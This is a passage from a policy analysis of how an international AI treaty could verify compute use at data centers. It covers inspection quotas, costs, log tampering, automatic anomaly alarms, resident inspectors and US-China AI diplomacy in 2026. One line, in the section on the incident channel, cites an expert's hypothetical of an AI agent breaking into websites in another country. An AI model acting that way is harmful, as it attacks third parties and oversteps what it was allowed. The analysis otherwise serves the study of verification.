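| Logs built into chips | With some, but owners may have to replace others | Neither side trusts the other's suppliers |
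| Devices on the network | Yes, in the weaker versions | Proving that the traffic came only from the declared job |
| Power meters and repeat calculations | Yes | Spotting code or data that someone designed to pass the check |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Staff may stay loyal or lie convincingly |

In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that only the last of these methods needed relatively little preparation. They thought states could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues concluded the same year that rules on data center computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort.

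The outlook had changed little by August 2026. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, wrote that it "remains conjecture" whether monitors can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the other side is a state. Daley cited recent progress in reducing information leaks, but only in six narrowly defined verification tasks.

### Sixty sites and six visits

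How often inspectors would need to visit depends partly on whether this equipment works. The Convention limits inspections of a country's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to three a year plus 5% of its declared sites. Under the same limit, a country that declared 60 AI data centers would receive at most six visits a year. The table compares this with one visit to each site a year, and with a compromise that favours the largest sites. It assumes that each visit takes 18 inspector days, the 2024 average for a Schedule 2 plant.

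| Rule | Visits a year | Full round | Inspector days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical ceiling | 6 | 10 years | 108 |
| Every site once a year | 60 | 1 year | 1,080 |
| Ten largest sites yearly, the other 50 every five years | 20 | 5 years | 360 |

Inspecting each site once every ten years would be too slow even for counting chips, because an operator could install a new generation of hardware and replace it before inspectors arrived. If inspectors instead chose six sites at random each year, regardless of earlier visits, about 35% of the sites would still be uninspected after ten years.

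Annual visits would not be expensive by the industry's standards. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, 11 could do the work. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari says international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, 11 inspectors would cost $5.5 million a year, or about 2% of the price of 10,000 H100s. Many of them would only need to count chips and check seals, which technicians on ordinary salaries could do.

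Even monthly visits would miss most of what the chips did unless inspectors had trustworthy logs. Between two annual visits, a site with 10,000 chips would have time for about 300 training runs at the banned level. If the logs could be trusted, a visit every five years might be enough for a small site, because the logs would cover the whole period.

The number of visits would be a political choice. Daley recalls that during the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from the scientists who knew how well instruments could detect an explosion. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

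### Secrets, records and samples

Managed access would be harder to apply at a data center than at a chemical plant. A chemical company can black out the name of a catalyst and still show how much product it made. An AI company's training code and data may be both the evidence inspectors need and the secrets the company most wants to keep.

Even a chip count can be sensitive. Daley points out that a monitor who studied a site's chips, connections and network traffic could learn how quickly a country can bring its computing capacity into use, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. He therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they don't need.

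Relying on the host's records is also riskier at a data center than at a chemical plant. When a chemical plant sells its product, the customer has an invoice too, so a false figure in the plant's records may not match the customer's. When an AI company trains a model on its own chips, there may be no second set of records. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and hidden hardware as ways to defeat a data center inspection. IAEA inspectors put numbered seals on nuclear material and check for tampering when they return. Inspectors could partly address the problem by sealing the devices that record a data center's work in the same way.

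Chemical inspectors rarely take samples. The nearest equivalent to sampling at a data center is rerunning a random piece of a declared job on a trusted computer. Building that computer would be expensive, but each check after that could run automatically. States would have to make the checks compulsory from the start, because they would probably become rare too if each one needed the host's consent, as off-site laboratory analysis does at an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF).

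### Can automatic alarms replace accusations?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI treaty that does not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another, as the Convention's unused challenge inspections do. Their proposal came from a research workshop at Uppsala University in Sweden in April 2026. It would start with continuous monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a state asked. An anomaly in computing use could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

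The strongest argument for this order is that computing continues between inspections. The order also has some historical support. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This shows that remote monitoring is practical for an international body, but not that it catches more violations. Organisations such as the IAEA may use it more because they watch fixed facilities for decades.

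An automatic alarm would also spare governments the awkward decision of whether to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. This can explain only part of the record on chemical weapons, because states have not requested one against countries without such allies either. But an automatic alarm would also help when states hesitate for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation or of exposing a spy.

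False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a system checks each of the 60 sites once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. It would produce about 22 false alarms a year, more than three times the number of visits the chemical ceiling allows. Inspectors could settle some of them with a phone call or a request for logs. But if the system triggered challenge inspections too readily, governments would soon demand the right to overrule it, and the decision to inspect would be political again.

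The alarm also depends on data from the host. A government that controls the electricity company and the cloud provider could keep the alarm from going off by supplying false figures. The approach is much stronger when other states hold some of the evidence, such as export records and satellite images. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should protect this kind of observation. Their data contain ten clauses that forbid states to interfere with each other's surveillance, all in treaties between two countries.

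### Does better monitoring also mean better spying?

Daley agrees that monitoring is useful, but thinks improving it could make an agreement harder to reach. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would keep developing AI but have less reason to fear a surprise.

The software that detects an undeclared run can also reveal other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or when it expects to finish a new model. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore provide less data, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could then use that doubt to demand more access, which would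 increase the fear of spying.

This is a good reason to be cautious about a scheme that starts by collecting as much data as possible, as the Uppsala proposal might, but it is a weaker objection to monitoring in general. An annual count of serial numbers reveals much less than a live record of network traffic, and governments could begin with the count. Daley himself wants to slow the cycle rather than abandon monitoring. He proposes that both sides test the equipment together, measure what it leaks and agree in advance on how much uncertainty they can accept. Scientists from many countries did similar work for two decades before states agreed on a nuclear test ban treaty, a pace he considers much too slow for AI.

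Daley's argument also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. If one expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let the other monitor it, even if the equipment protects its secrets well.

### Could inspectors stay at the site?

Scher and colleagues would start inspections before the equipment matures, giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips while engineers develop methods that need fewer visits. They argue that a country could probably get around remote checks if nobody knew where its chips were. An owner might decline to install the software update that made the checks possible.

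Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Resident inspectors at a data center could similarly confirm that no chips left the building and that nobody touched the seals or meters. They could also see maintenance and cable changes that an inspector visiting five years later would miss.

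The method does not scale well. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people, so the 60 sites would need 600. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors worldwide, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Placing resident inspectors at only the ten largest sites would be more realistic, but would still take about 100 people for one country.

A person standing beside a server can't see what it is calculating, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk were checking large missiles that they could measure as they left the factory. Physical access to a data center can make up for weak locks, seals and tamper protection, but it can't replace the logs. An inspector who works in the building every day also has more chances to spy than one who visits once a year.

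### Treating data centers as military sites

A government might respond to all these proposals by classifying its large data centers as military sites. The strongest argument for this is that the same chips can be used to serve customers and, later that day, to plan a cyberattack or analyse intelligence. A foreign inspector would learn where this capacity is and how the state protects it, which would be valuable in a war. On this view, an AI data center is more like a command post than a paint factory, and a company's consent shouldn't decide whether inspectors are admitted.

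But military status has not always kept inspectors out. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side 18 inspections a year, which included counting warheads on deployed missiles. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I and New START scored highest, at 59 and 57. The paper attributes such scores to political symmetry, because both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19 because it lacks strict checks, even though the weapons it covers are highly dangerous.

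The same approach might work for AI if China and the United States gave each other an equal number of visits. Each would count chips at a few sites of its choice without seeing what the chips are used for. Such an arrangement can end easily. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Wan and colleagues are doubtful about going further, because deep access to AI systems and training data would be harder to carry out and to justify than reporting rules.

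If a state kept inspectors out altogether by calling its data centers military, other governments would have to judge the largest ones from satellite images and their own intelligence.

### What Beijing and Washington have said

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their 2026 statements concern risks and incidents. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that after President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing the agreement in almost the same words,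 except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither description mentions inspectors or access to data centers.

An incident channel does not require access to data centers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow.

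On 10 November, before another summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

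Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the other could check this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

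In these statements, neither government accepts or rejects foreign inspectors at data centers. Either may have taken a position in private, and their silence does not mean they would refuse.

Both countries are more open to inspection at home. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, although the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In the United States, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees. Through these arrangements, officials and evaluators in both countries could learn how to inspect a laboratory or data center, but neither would let a foreign government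 gather its own evidence.

China and the United States already admit foreign inspectors to commercial chemical plants, under rules that bind other countries too. Either government would accept an annual chip count at a few civilian sites much more easily than permanent monitoring of what the chips do. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could be a first step if the two countries extended it from AI models to chip-monitoring equipment and tried that equipment at a data center that held no secrets.
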